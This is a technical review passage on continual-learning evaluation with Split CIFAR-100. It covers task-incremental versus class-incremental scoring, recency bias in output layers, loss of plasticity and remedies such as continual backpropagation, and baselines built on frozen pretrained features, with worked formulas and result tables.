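### How often the network finds the right task

Some methods answer the 100-way question by first identifying the task and then choosing among its ten classes. Henning, Cervera and colleagues (2021), in *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning*, tested this on the same kind of split, also with a ResNet-18. Their simplest version is the hypernetwork of von Oswald and colleagues, which generates a separate set of classifier weights for each task. The method runs each image through all ten classifiers and uses the most confident prediction. If it picks the wrong task, the answer counts as wrong.

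With the task known, this method averaged 85.25% just after each task and 85.16% at the end, so it forgot almost nothing. When it had to work out the task, it scored 40.35%. An answer is right only if both steps are right:

share correct = share with the right task × accuracy on those images

If the images whose task the method identifies correctly are as easy to classify as the rest, about 85% of them are classified correctly, and the method identifies the task for 40.35 / 85.16 = 47% of images. Without that assumption, the share lies between 40% and 55%. The lower bound is the method's accuracy, since every correct answer needs the right task. The upper bound adds the 14.8% of images that the method misclassifies even when it is given the task, since at most that many can have the right task and the wrong class. The true share is probably below 47%, because the network is more likely to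 make a decisive prediction on an image it recognises easily.

The method does far better than picking one of the ten tasks at random, which would be right 10% of the time, but it is still wrong on about half of all images. Forgetting isn't the reason, because Henning and colleagues also trained ten separate networks, which cannot forget, and their accuracy fell from 89.5% to 50.8% when they had to identify the task in the same way. Each network had seen only its own ten classes, so its training never taught it to be unsure about images of anything else.

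The images hold more information about the task than this. The joint network of Wang and colleagues, which was trained on all the classes together, scored 71.3% when choosing among all 100 classes and 91.3% when told the task. Dividing the first score by the second suggests that it chose a class from the right task about 78% of the time. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, identifying the task is itself a class-incremental problem, so adding a component that guesses the task only moves the difficulty to that component.

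### Why the newest classes win

Most networks have one output unit per class and choose the class with the highest score, without guessing the task as a separate step. The ordinary training rule biases these scores toward the classes trained last.

The network turns its scores z into probabilities by

p(j) = e^z(j) / (the sum of e^z(k) over all classes k)

and the loss on an image is −log p(y), where y is the correct class. Differentiating gives the effect of each score on the loss. For the correct class it is p(y) − 1, which is negative, so training raises that score. For every other class j it is p(j), which is positive, so training lowers that score, and lowers it more if the network thought the class likely.

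During the tenth task, the correct answer is always one of the ten new classes. The 90 old classes are therefore wrong for every image, so training only pushes their scores down. The pushes on all 100 scores for an image add up to zero, so the new classes together gain whatever the old classes lose.

It might seem that this would lower an old class's score only on the new images. But the score of a class is w·h + b, where h is the list of features, w holds the unit's weights and b is its constant. If a new image has features h, one step of gradient descent at learning rate α changes the score of old class j on any other image, with features h′, by

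−α p(j) × (h·h′ + 1)

The features in these networks typically come from a ReLU and are never negative, so h·h′ is zero or positive, and the score falls or stays the same on every image. It falls most on images that resemble the new ones. If the tenth task includes otters, the first otters will probably get a high score for "beaver", and correcting that mistake also lowers the "beaver" score of real beavers.

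Here are invented scores for the photograph of the beaver:

| | Beaver (task 1) | Tulip (task 1) | Otter (task 10) | Skyscraper (task 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After task 10 | 5 | −2 | 7 | 1 |

Both old scores have fallen by 4, so "beaver" still leads "tulip" by 7 points, and the network classifies the image correctly if it is given the task. Without the task, it predicts "otter", though its features may be as good as before.

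With a separate output head per task, training on a new task doesn't change the old heads, because only the current task's classes enter the formula for p. Such task-incremental experiments therefore remove the problem from both training and testing.

Farquhar and Gal (2018) come close to isolating the effect in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*. They trained networks with a single shared head on MNIST, two digits at a time. Networks trained with elastic weight consolidation or a related method, variational continual learning, ended up classifying only the newest pair of digits correctly. When Farquhar and Gal kept the same training but ruled out, at test time, digits from outside the image's task, both methods did well. The networks could still tell a 0 from a 1, but without that restriction they might label a 1 as a 7.

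Henning and colleagues got a similar result on the same MNIST tasks. Elastic weight consolidation scored 27% with one growing set of outputs. It scored 48% with a separate head for each task, when the head with the most confident prediction was chosen at test time.

Equalising the scores wouldn't remove a second obstacle. A network that learns beavers in task 1 and otters in task 10 never has to tell one from the other during training. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is why methods that only protect old knowledge fail on class-incremental tests. Perfect protection would preserve the network's ability to tell beavers from tulips and otters from skyscrapers, but wouldn't teach it to tell beavers from otters. Replay does teach this, because stored beavers appear in the same batches as otters, and they also push the "beaver" score back up. Another solution is to build a separate model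 of each class and choose the class whose model fits the image best. Van de Ven and colleagues tested a classifier of this type, which scored 46.8% on their class-incremental split, 3 points below joint training and better than any other method they tested, though it relied on the frozen features.

### What an average of 10% means

Suppose a network gets every image of the last task right and every image of the other nine wrong. Its average accuracy is

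(9 × 0% + 1 × 100%) / 10 = 10%

With 20 tasks, a network that classifies the newest task perfectly and gets all the others wrong would have an average accuracy of 5%. This is well above the 1% expected from guessing, so it can be mistaken for slight retention of every task.

Many published scores are close to this value. The plain network in the 2024 table scored 9.3%, about what it would get with 90% accuracy on the last task and almost none on the others. In the same experiments, seven methods meant to reduce forgetting scored between 8.1% and 9.7% with the task withheld and between 21% and 48% with the task known. A-GEM beat an online version of elastic weight consolidation by 27 points on the task-incremental test but by 1 point on the class-incremental test. A network with a class-incremental score near 10% is therefore nearly useless at choosing among all 100 classes, but it may still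 be good at telling apart the classes within an old task, which the score doesn't measure.

Reporting both scores avoids this problem, and it takes little extra work if the network has a single head, because the experimenter can test the same network twice. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) reports both for CIFAR-10.

### What Farquhar and Gal asked for

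Farquhar and Gal thought that the usual tests made penalties on weight changes look much better than they were, for three reasons. Multi-head tests assume that the task is known, in which case a separate classifier for each task would usually do better. Pixel-permuted MNIST makes the tasks too dissimilar. A scrambled image is unlike anything the network was trained on, so the network's predictions are uncertain, whereas new situations in real life tend to resemble old ones and cause confident mistakes. Tests with only two tasks may not reveal problems that appear later. For instance, elastic weight consolidation estimates which weights matter near one particular setting of the weights, and the estimate may be wrong once training on many tasks has moved the network far from there.

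They argued that the experiments were badly designed, so moving from MNIST to harder images wouldn't fix the problem, and they cited Zenke and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment as an example. They proposed five requirements, which they illustrated with a rover exploring Mars. The last column compares these requirements with how researchers used Split CIFAR-100 in 2026.

| Requirement | For the rover | Split CIFAR-100 in 2026 |
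|---|---|---|
| Later tasks resemble earlier ones | New terrain looks like old terrain | Met |
| All tasks share one output head | It drives the same motors everywhere | Some papers |
| No task labels at test time | Nobody tells it which terrain it is on | Some papers |
| No unlimited retraining on old tasks | It can't practise on terrain it has left | Mostly met, but many methods store images |
| More than two tasks | It may meet any number of terrains | Met, usually with 10 or 20 |

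Papers still differ on the second and third requirements. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) calls class-incremental testing the standard protocol, and *IDER* (2026) uses it for CIFAR-100 with ten tasks of ten classes. Lillo and Cheney use it with 20 tasks of five classes and store no images, which meets all five requirements. In contrast, *CARES* (2026) tells the network which task each image comes from at test time. Shah, Arya and colleagues do the same in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026), and also use a separate head for each task.

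The fourth requirement is harder to judge, because Farquhar and Gal ruled out only unconstrained retraining. *CARES* keeps 100 images, one per class, while Shah and colleagues keep up to 5,000, a tenth of the training set. Farquhar and Gal warn that even a small store could break privacy law in some applications. But in their experiments, the penalty methods still failed after cycling through the tasks several times, so Farquhar and Gal thought breaking the requirement might not bias a comparison.

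They also said that a paper could ignore a requirement if it prominently disclosed doing so. *CARES* and Shah and colleagues both state that they use task-incremental tests, so they at least meet this condition.

### When the task really is known

Hsu and colleagues wanted more work on tests without task labels, because in practice there is usually little information about which task applies. Van de Ven and colleagues reply that there is sometimes plenty, since someone who learns several sports or musical instruments nearly always knows which one they are playing. Farquhar and Gal accept that some applications come with task labels, and object mainly to treating success there as success in general.

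In an intermediate case, a device isn't told its task but may see many images in a row from the same one. Henning and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 divided into five tasks. Their best method scored 61.9% when it had to infer the task from each image alone, 92.9% when it could use 100 images from the same task together, and 95.4% when it was given the task. Weak evidence about the task from each image adds up quickly, so 100-way classification of shuffled test images may be an unnecessarily severe test for a robot that stays in one place for a while.

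Van de Ven and colleagues argue that the main problem with task-incremental tests is that researchers compare their methods with too weak a baseline. If the task is known, a separate small network for each task forgets nothing, so a method that shares one network is only worthwhile if it does better than that. They divided the available parameters among ten such networks, which shared the frozen convolutional layers, and got 76.8% on Split CIFAR-100. All eight methods they tested beat the plain network's 61.4%, but only two beat the separate networks: learning without forgetting, with 78.6%, and a method that replays internally generated features, with 79.1%. Elastic weight consolidation and ordinary replay both scored slightly below the separate networks. On this view, a task-incremental score mostly measures transfer, since a method can only beat separate networks by using what it learned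 on one task to do better on another.

Shah and colleagues' results show that a method's apparent gain still depends on what it is compared with. Their best method reached 75.6% with 5,000 stored images, compared with 29.9% for a plain network and 68.6% for ordinary replay. They compared it with twelve other learners, but not with separate networks. One of the twelve, GDumb, ignores the sequence and trains a network from scratch on the stored images. With only 1,000 stored images it scored 37.6%, while elastic weight consolidation, which trained on the full data of every task, scored 35.0%.

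## CIFAR-100 classes added while old data are kept: a test of plasticity alone

In most class-incremental tests, the network sees few or no old images, so its score depends heavily on what it forgets. In one experiment of *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues instead kept all the old images. A ResNet-18 first trains on five CIFAR-100 classes for 200 epochs. Five more classes then join the training set, and the network trains on all the classes so far for another 200 epochs. This repeats until it has trained on all 100 classes, after 4,000 epochs.

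Once added, a class stays in the training set. If the network gets worse at recognizing beavers while it learns otters, it trains on beavers again in the same epoch and can correct the mistake. Each stage is therefore ordinary joint training, except that the weights come from the previous stage instead of random initialization.

### Comparison with a fresh network

Accuracy falls as the number of classes grows, even if the network loses no plasticity, because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among five. A falling curve therefore doesn't indicate loss of plasticity here, though it would on a stream of equally hard tasks. Dohare and colleagues compared the continually trained network at each stage with a new one trained from scratch on the same classes.

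The continued network was at first more accurate than the fresh one because it already had useful features. It began to fall behind after about 40 classes, and with all 100 it was about 5 percentage points less accurate. Both had been trained on the same images by then, so the gap comes from the order in which the continued network received them.

The continued network performed worse than a fresh one despite using 10.5 times as much computation. If 200 epochs on five classes take one unit of computation, the 20 stages take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units, while training a fresh network on only the final stage takes 20.

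The newest classes alone can't account for the gap. They make up 5% of the test images at the last stage, so

overall gap = 0.05 × gap on the new classes + 0.95 × gap on the old classes

Even if the fresh network got every new-class image right and the continued one got every one wrong, the gap would be only 5 points. The actual gap was larger, so the continued network must also have been worse on the 95 classes it had trained on before. The experiment therefore measures how well a network can learn all the classes, old and new, from its current weights. Unlike random-label tests, it also measures accuracy on images not used in training.

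Plasticity can be damaged without a long sequence of tasks. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, trained a ResNet-18 on 70 CIFAR-100 classes and then on all 100, with every old image available. Continuing from the old weights was slower and less accurate than training from scratch. When they first multiplied the old weights by 0.4 and added a little random noise, a one-off version of shrink and perturb, the continued network was faster and more accurate than the fresh one. Combined with other changes to training, this let it match the fresh network's accuracy with 2.7 times less computation.

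### Continual backpropagation step by step

Dohare and colleagues found that shrink and perturb reduced the gap in their experiment and that continual backpropagation, their own method, eliminated it. Continual backpropagation is ordinary training with a small amount of resetting added at each update:

1. For every hidden unit, multiply the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. Keep a running average of this number, called the unit's utility.
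2. Set aside the units that the method reset recently.
3. Among the rest, pick a very small share with the lowest utility.
4. Give those units new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero.

Jučas (2025), in *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*, writes the utility as

u ← η u + (1 − η) × |h| × (sum of |w| over the outgoing weights)

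where h is the unit's output and η, the decay rate, is typically 0.99. Suppose a unit has a utility of 1.0, an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. Its current contribution is 2 × 1.0 = 2.0, and its utility rises to 0.99 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 2.0 = 1.01.

Setting a new unit's outgoing weights to zero keeps it from disturbing the network's predictions. But this also makes the unit's contribution zero, so without step 2 the method would soon reset the unit again, before it had time to learn anything.

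The resets are rare. In a rerun of the experiment with batches of 100 images, the best reset rate tried was one in a million units per update. At that rate, a layer of 512 units would have one unit reset roughly every 2,000 updates. Over the whole experiment, which takes about 1.05 million updates, a layer would have about as many resets as it has units.

### The result depends on the training recipe

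The rerun in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) had a different outcome. It largely followed the original design but left out the random changes to the images and the gradual lowering of the learning rate. Continual backpropagation lost plasticity, whereas a plain L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, preserved it.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Random image changes and L2 penalties both limit overfitting, so continual backpropagation may need them to match a fresh network on new images. The best reset rate was the lowest that Prakash and colleagues tried, so an even lower rate might have done better.

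They attribute loss of plasticity to a loss surface that is almost flat in most directions when the network starts a new task, so gradient descent makes little progress. On this benchmark, though, their measure of flatness clearly tracked accuracy only over the first ten stages. By the last stage, the network has already trained on 95 of the 100 classes, so it starts close to a solution, where the surface tends to be flat anyway.

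### Resetting weights instead of units

Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, repeated the experiment with a Vision Transformer, training for 100 epochs per stage instead of 200. They also introduced a method that resets individual weights. At intervals, it scores each weight by |w × g|, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The method then redraws every weight whose score is below a set fraction of its layer's average. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.02, so the method would redraw the larger weight first.

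Resetting single weights discards less at a time than resetting whole units. In preliminary tests on pixel-permuted MNIST, resetting whole units worked poorly in networks with only ten units per layer and in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard range. Vision Transformers normally use layer normalisation.

Without any resets, the transformer ended almost 10 points below a fresh one. Much of the gap came from one type of parameter, the learned scale γ by which layer normalisation multiplies values after standardising them. γ shrank drastically over the stages, which weakened the error signals passing back through the layer. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues replaced γ with 1 + γ, the gap fell to 4 points. They trained with an L2 penalty, which pulls parameters towards zero. If the penalty applied to γ, it would explain the improvement, because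 pulling γ towards zero would now keep the scale near 1.

With this change in place, they compared the remedies over 20 runs:

| Method | Result relative to a fresh transformer |
|---|---|
| Resetting weights | Smaller drop and stable training, but still slightly behind in the last stages |
| Continual backpropagation and ReDo | Similar to resetting weights for 19 stages, then unstable in the last |
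| Shrink and perturb | Still lost plasticity, but trained more stably than with no remedy |

The comparison somewhat favours resetting weights, because it covered every parameter, while the two unit-based methods acted only between fully connected layers. No version of either exists yet for attention layers, which make up much of a transformer. Without the change to γ, none of the methods narrowed the gap.

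### Class-split CIFAR-100 scores only the new classes

Recent papers on plasticity often use a simpler test called class-split CIFAR-100. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection*, each task has five new classes with 500 images each, and the network trains on them for 20 epochs without seeing the old images again. The main score is the average accuracy on training batches during the task, and the paper also reports test accuracy for each task. It defines no score for classes from earlier tasks, so a network that forgot every old class at each switch could still get a perfect score.

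A network can fail this test by losing plasticity. With concatenated ReLU, accuracy dropped to almost random after about ten tasks. But earlier training can also help, as it did in the 2017 experiments. The paper's own method did better than a network restarted for every task, which learns from only the current task's 2,500 images. In the experiment of Dohare and colleagues, the fresh network trains on every image the continued one has seen, so it is a much stronger baseline.

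The same paper also includes a class-incremental test with a ResNet-18, following Dohare and colleagues. The test measures accuracy on all 100 classes from the start, so a network that knows only five classes can score at most 5%, and this maximum rises by 5 points per stage. Because the curves rise partly as a result of the growing training set, only the differences between methods are informative.

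*NeuMoSync* also includes class-split CIFAR-100, and a Tiny ImageNet version in which each task has two new classes. *Intrinsic preservation of plasticity in continual quantum learning* (2025) uses the name Split CIFAR-100 for 3,000 two-class tasks, so each class appears in 60 tasks on average, in different pairs. Ordinary networks with sine-shaped activation functions kept perfect training accuracy throughout, but their test accuracy steadily declined.

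Split into tasks of five classes each, CIFAR-100 provides only 20 tasks. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) found that its own activation functions did better on such a sequence, mostly in the final tasks, but warns against concluding much about plasticity from this because the tasks are few and small. The warning seems right, since a decline can begin late, as it did on ImageNet.

### Two choices that decide what the split measures

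Whether Split CIFAR-100 tests retention or plasticity depends on which old images the network may train on and which classes count towards the score.

| Old images | Classes scored | What lowers the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld or only a few stored | All tasks, with the task known | Forgetting, or poor initial learning | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato |
| Withheld or only a few stored | All classes so far, with the task withheld | The same, plus confusion between tasks | van de Ven and colleagues |
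| Withheld | Only the newest classes | Poor learning of new classes | Class-split CIFAR-100 |
| All kept | All classes so far | Harm from earlier training | Dohare and colleagues |

The last two rows test plasticity, but not whether a network can retain old classes with little memory. A method that closes the gap when all old images are available might lose most of its accuracy on old classes if those images were unavailable.

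Keeping all the old data is often realistic. CIFAR-100's training images take up about 154 MB uncompressed, and Verwimp and colleagues estimate that hard disks to store ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, cost about a fiftieth as much as training a large Vision Transformer on it once. Computation may limit companies with ample storage more than storage does, unless privacy rules forbid keeping the data.

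### Restoring plasticity can increase forgetting

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues didn't study forgetting, but they think resetting probably makes it worse, since it erases parts of the network that the current task doesn't use. Keeping the old images could hide this effect, because a unit's utility decays when the network stops using it. With a decay rate of 0.99, only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% of a unit's old utility is left after 500 updates. If the network trains only on otters, a unit that helps it recognise beavers will soon have low utility. With all the old data, a batch of 100 images at the last stage contains about one image per class, so the unit still counts as useful.

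Jučas tested forgetting directly, on pixel-permuted MNIST with no old data kept. After 40 tasks, networks trained with continual backpropagation retained less of those tasks than networks trained with any of four alternatives: plain gradient descent, Adam, L2 regularisation, and shrink and perturb. When the first task was repeated every 100 tasks, 25 times in all, retention of it still did not improve with continual backpropagation. Networks trained with Adam and plain gradient descent retained more but were much less plastic.

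Jučas used settings tuned for plasticity for every method except Adam, so a version tuned for both plasticity and retention would probably forget less. Resetting units less often did reduce forgetting, as did resetting only half of each chosen unit's weights, which slightly improved memory of the first 40 tasks without reducing plasticity. But lower decay rates helped the network retain the recurring task, which doesn't fit the explanation based on utility because they make the average lose information about old tasks even sooner.

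Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest calculating utility from both old and new data and combining resets with a replay method such as iCaRL. Neither study tried this on CIFAR-100 with a limited store of old images, which would test retention and plasticity together.

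## Frozen features and high scores: which ability Split CIFAR-100 rewards

A network could score well on most class-incremental tests by learning new classes throughout, or by learning its first classes well and then hardly changing. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, found that most of the published methods they tested succeeded in the second way.

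### Retraining the output layer at every stage

A class-incremental score depends on both the features and the output layer, which tends to favour the newest classes. To judge the features alone, Kim and Han saved a copy of the network after each stage and froze its features. They then trained a new output layer on the full training data for all classes, including those the copy had never seen. This breaks the rules of class-incremental learning, but they did it only to measure the features. If the last copy's features score higher than the first copy's, the network learned something useful in between.

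They used ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and no CIFAR data. They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 classes, then on five further groups of 100, with 20 stored images per old class. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network jointly on all the classes available at each stage. The table gives some of their results in percent. The first two columns use the retrained output layer, and the last uses the output layer the method produced.

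| Method | Features after 500 classes | Features after 1,000 classes | Final accuracy with its own output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network with stored images | 60.4 | 52.2 | 31.5 |
| iCaRL | 61.8 | 53.9 | 17.2 |
| LUCIR | 62.1 | 62.8 | 41.0 |
| AFC | 62.9 | 62.9 | 59.0 |
| DER | 60.0 | 66.9 | 63.8 |
| Joint training | 60.4 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

The features of the plain network and iCaRL got worse. LUCIR and AFC, which both restrict how far the features can move, ended with features about as good as those they started with. Three similar methods (SSIL, POD and AANet) also changed by a point or less. Joint training improved by 10.4 points, so there was plenty left to learn after the first 500 classes.

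A flat average could result from gains on new classes cancelling losses on old ones, so Kim and Han also measured accuracy on each group of classes separately. AFC's accuracy hardly changed on any group. LUCIR and AANet improved on each new group while training on it, then lost most of the gain at the next stage.

LUCIR and AFC ended with equally good features, but their final accuracies were 18 points apart. Most of that gap must come from their output layers. A method may therefore get a better class-incremental score only because its output layer is less biased, with no difference in the retention or plasticity of its features.

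DER was the only published method in the comparison whose features clearly improved. It freezes the whole feature extractor after each stage and adds a new one for the next group, so it ended with six ResNet-18s. Kim and Han shared the lower layers and duplicated only the top ones, which gave slightly better results (68.4% with the retrained output layer) and cut the computation by up to 65%.

They also built a method that freezes the network after the first 500 classes, so it cannot learn new features from later ones. For each later group, it trains only new output rows, for about 10 epochs instead of the usual 90 to 120. It reached 60.5%, higher than every published method they tested except DER.

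The long first stage can't fully explain these results. When the network started with 100 classes instead of 500, AFC's features improved from 42.1% to 48.8% over the whole sequence, while joint training reached 70.8%.

### The newest classes on CIFAR-100

The closest comparison on CIFAR-100 comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PASS++*. Their network learned 50 classes first and then ten groups of five, without storing old images. Their method, PASS++, keeps the mean feature vector of each old class and generates artificial features around it while the network learns new classes. They compared it with SSRE, an earlier method that also stores no images.

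On the last five classes, SSRE scored 44.32% and PASS++ 78.80%. Their accuracies on all 100 classes were 55.10% and 57.69%. Since the last group makes up 5% of the test images, the accuracy on the other 95 classes follows:

SSRE: (55.10 − 0.05 × 44.32) / 0.95 = 55.7%

PASS++: (57.69 − 0.05 × 78.80) / 0.95 = 56.6%

The two methods were almost equal on the older classes and 34 points apart on the newest, but their overall scores differed by only 2.6 points.

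Papers with this kind of split often lead with average incremental accuracy, the mean over all stages of the accuracy on the classes seen so far. This measure hides the difference even more. The first 50 classes make up the whole test after the first stage, 50 of 55 classes after the second, and half of the test at the end, so they carry about 70% of the weight over the 11 stages. The last five classes count only at the final stage, with a weight of 0.05 / 11 = 0.45%, so a lead of 34.5 points on them adds only 0.16 points to the average. A method that freezes a good network after the first 50 classes therefore loses very little on this measure.

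High accuracy on the newest classes is weak evidence of plasticity, though. PASS++ scored 22 points higher on the newest classes than on the rest, so its output layer may favour them, and a plain network that forgets all the old classes would score even higher on the newest ones. SSRE leans towards the old classes instead. Retraining the output layer, as Kim and Han did, would show how much of the 34 points comes from better features.

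Features learned from 40 CIFAR-100 classes are not enough to classify the other 60 well. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 40 classes, froze it, and assigned images from all 100 classes to the class with the nearest average feature vector. Accuracy was 66.4% on the 40 training classes and 31.0% on the other 60. When the choice was limited to those 60, accuracy on them rose only to 40.6%.

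They then made the first stage harder by rotating every training image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treating each rotation of a class as a separate class, so the network had to distinguish 160 classes instead of 40. Accuracy on the 60 classes it had never trained on rose from 31.0% to 46.9%, while accuracy on the original 40 stayed about the same. A method can thus improve its score on later tasks through better training in the first stage, even if it learns nothing afterwards.

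### Networks that arrive already trained

Many recent methods start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and then the early features may be good enough for nearly everything in CIFAR-100. Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, measured how far such a network gets with no feature learning. They took a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, froze it, and classified by the nearest class mean:

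mean of class k = average of h(x) over its training images

prediction = the class whose mean is closest to h(x)

where h(x) is the feature vector of image x. Each mean depends only on the images of its own class, so later tasks can't disturb it, and the order of the tasks makes no difference.

A classifier on frozen features scored 83.7% on Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks of ten classes, without being told which task each test image came from. The same network reached 90.9% when trained on all the data jointly. Training the whole network on the tasks in sequence gave 33.6%, and elastic weight consolidation gave 47.0%. Training an ordinary output layer in sequence on the same frozen features gave only 17.7%, so the choice of classifier made a 66-point difference.

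The result depends on the data set and the network. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) compared class means with DSDM, a continual learning method, using the same features from a smaller pretrained network, a ResNet-18. Class means were slightly better on CIFAR-10 and clearly better on CORe50, a collection of household objects, but worse on CIFAR-100.

Part of the advantage may come from overlap between the pretraining classes and the test classes. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues used a transformer pretrained on only 611 ImageNet classes, after removing 389 that overlapped with CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet. One method, L2P, had come within 7 points of joint training on Split CIFAR-100 with the usual pretrained network. With the new network, it scored 61.7%, 21 points below joint training. The new network was also smaller and had seen fewer classes, so overlap explains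 only some of the change.

### Adapting once, then freezing

First-session adaptation is a compromise between a frozen network and one that keeps changing. Panos, Kobe and colleagues (2023), in *First Session Adaptation*, start with a pretrained network and proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune the network on the first task with an ordinary output layer.
2. Discard that output layer and freeze the rest of the network.
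3. For every task, including the first, fit a classifier by linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which needs only running totals of the features.

LDA resembles the nearest class mean but gives less weight to features that vary widely across all images. The weights and constant for class k are

w = S⁻¹ m and b = ln(n / N) − ½ m·(S⁻¹ m)

where m is the class mean, n the number of images in the class, N the total number of images, and S the covariance matrix of the features with 1 added to each variance. Suppose two features are uncorrelated, with variances of 99 and 1, and two classes differ by 10 on the first and by 4 on the second. The squared distance between their means is 100 + 16, so the nearest class mean relies mostly on the first feature. In LDA the distance is 100/100 + 16/2 = 1 + 8, and the second feature matters most.

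The covariance matrix can be computed from three totals: the number of images, the sum of their features, and the sum of the products of each pair of features. The classifier is therefore the same after ten tasks as it would be if all the images had arrived at once. The features are trained only in the first step.

Panos and colleagues report that this beat the previous best methods in 15 of the 16 settings, and conclude that continuous adaptation isn't working as intended. They argue that later tasks usually resemble the first, so the ideal features change little after it, while further changes to the network risk forgetting. CIFAR-100 fits this assumption well because every task has small photographs from the same collection. Marouf, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Plasticity for First Session Adaptation Continual Learning*, found that the approach struggles when tasks differ more.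 To address this, they keep adjusting a few scaling parameters on unlabelled test images.

### Prompts for a frozen network

Prompt methods also keep the pretrained weights fixed. They change the features by learning a prompt, a handful of extra vectors that a Vision Transformer's attention layers combine with the vectors for the image's patches.

*DualPrompt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses one prompt shared by all tasks, which acts in the first two attention layers, and a separate prompt for each task, which acts in layers three to five. Each task also has a learned key. At test time, the image first passes through the unmodified network, and the key closest to the resulting features determines which task's prompt is used in a second pass. The prompts and keys add about 0.55% to the number of parameters.

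DualPrompt scored 86.5% on Split CIFAR-100 without storing any images. The score looks impressive beside elastic weight consolidation's 47.0%, but class means on frozen features had already reached 83.7%. Dividing a method's gain over the frozen baseline by the gain from joint training shows how much of the available improvement it achieved:

share = (method − frozen) / (joint − frozen)

For DualPrompt, this is (86.5 − 83.7) / (90.9 − 83.7) = 39%. L2P, its predecessor, draws its prompts from a single shared pool. The table compares both on Split CIFAR-100 and on Split ImageNet-R, whose images include cartoons, graffiti and origami.

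| | Split CIFAR-100 | Split ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Class means on frozen features | 83.7% | 55.6% |
| L2P | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| DualPrompt | 86.5% | 68.1% |
| Joint training | 90.9% | 79.1% |
| Share achieved by L2P | 2% | 25% |
| Share achieved by DualPrompt | 39% | 53% |

Learning can add only 7 points on Split CIFAR-100, compared with 24 on Split ImageNet-R. L2P learned something useful on Split ImageNet-R, but on Split CIFAR-100 it scored the same as a frozen network would.

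These shares probably overstate what the prompts learned, because the nearest class mean isn't the best classifier for frozen features. According to *Random Representations for Continual Learning*, a project page from the research group Precog, training only a linear classifier on pretrained features beats most methods that fine-tune the network or learn prompts.

### Baselines that skip continual learning

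*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) tests whether methods that store old images gain anything from training in sequence. Its method keeps a fixed-size store of images, divided evenly among the classes seen so far. When a new class arrives and the store is full, the method deletes random images from whichever class has the most. A store of 1,000 images holds 20 per class after 50 classes and 10 per class after 100. To make predictions, the method trains a new network on the stored images alone.

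GDumb has no continually trained network that could forget or lose plasticity, and it retains only its stored examples. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania nevertheless found that it beat recent methods in almost all of the settings those methods were designed for.

The DualPrompt paper reports results for GDumb on Split CIFAR-100, with every network starting from the same pretrained weights. With 5,000 stored images, GDumb scored 81.7% and four replay methods scored between 81.4% and 83.9%. The replay methods also trained on the other 45,000 images, but the best of them scored only 2.3 points higher than GDumb. With 1,000 stored images, GDumb scored 67.1%. Two of the replay methods scored lower and two scored higher, the best reaching 72.2%. The frozen network with class means stores no images, yet it scored higher than three of the four replay methods did with 5,000.

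GDumb is less useful as a model of how to learn. It needs a full training run before its predictions are up to date, and its accuracy depends heavily on how many images it stores. In Kim and Han's test, its accuracy with a retrained output layer fell from 61.0% after the first stage to about 57% after every later one. For this test, GDumb started each later stage with the network trained on the first 500 classes and trained it further on the stored images. This training made its features worse, while AFC's stayed as good as they had been.

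*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) questions the value of the learned features instead. Its baseline, RanDumb, transforms the raw pixels with a random function fixed before any data arrive, and trains a simple classifier on the result. RanDumb consistently beat deep networks trained by online continual learning, where each image arrives once. If random features do better, a network's score in this setting is weak evidence of how well it learns features.

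### The ranking depends on which layers can change

All these baselines restrict which parts of a network can learn. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) trained either all eight blocks of a ResNet-18 or only the last one, two, three or six. They ran five methods on CIFAR-100, MNIST and three MNIST-like data sets, with 11 task orders for each. The network started from random weights, so the frozen blocks stayed random. The task was known at test time.

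Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. Five methods form ten pairs, and τ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite order, divided by ten. The average τ ranged from 0.79 on KMNIST, where about one pair in ten was in opposite order, to 0.49 on Fashion MNIST, where about one in four was. The rankings differed most between training very few blocks and training all of them.

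On CIFAR-100, with ten tasks of ten classes, average accuracy was:

| Method | Last block | Last 3 blocks | Last 6 blocks | All 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 63% | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| Learning without forgetting | 62% | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 57% | 62% | 62% | 63% |
| Online elastic weight consolidation | 52% | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| Gradient episodic memory | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

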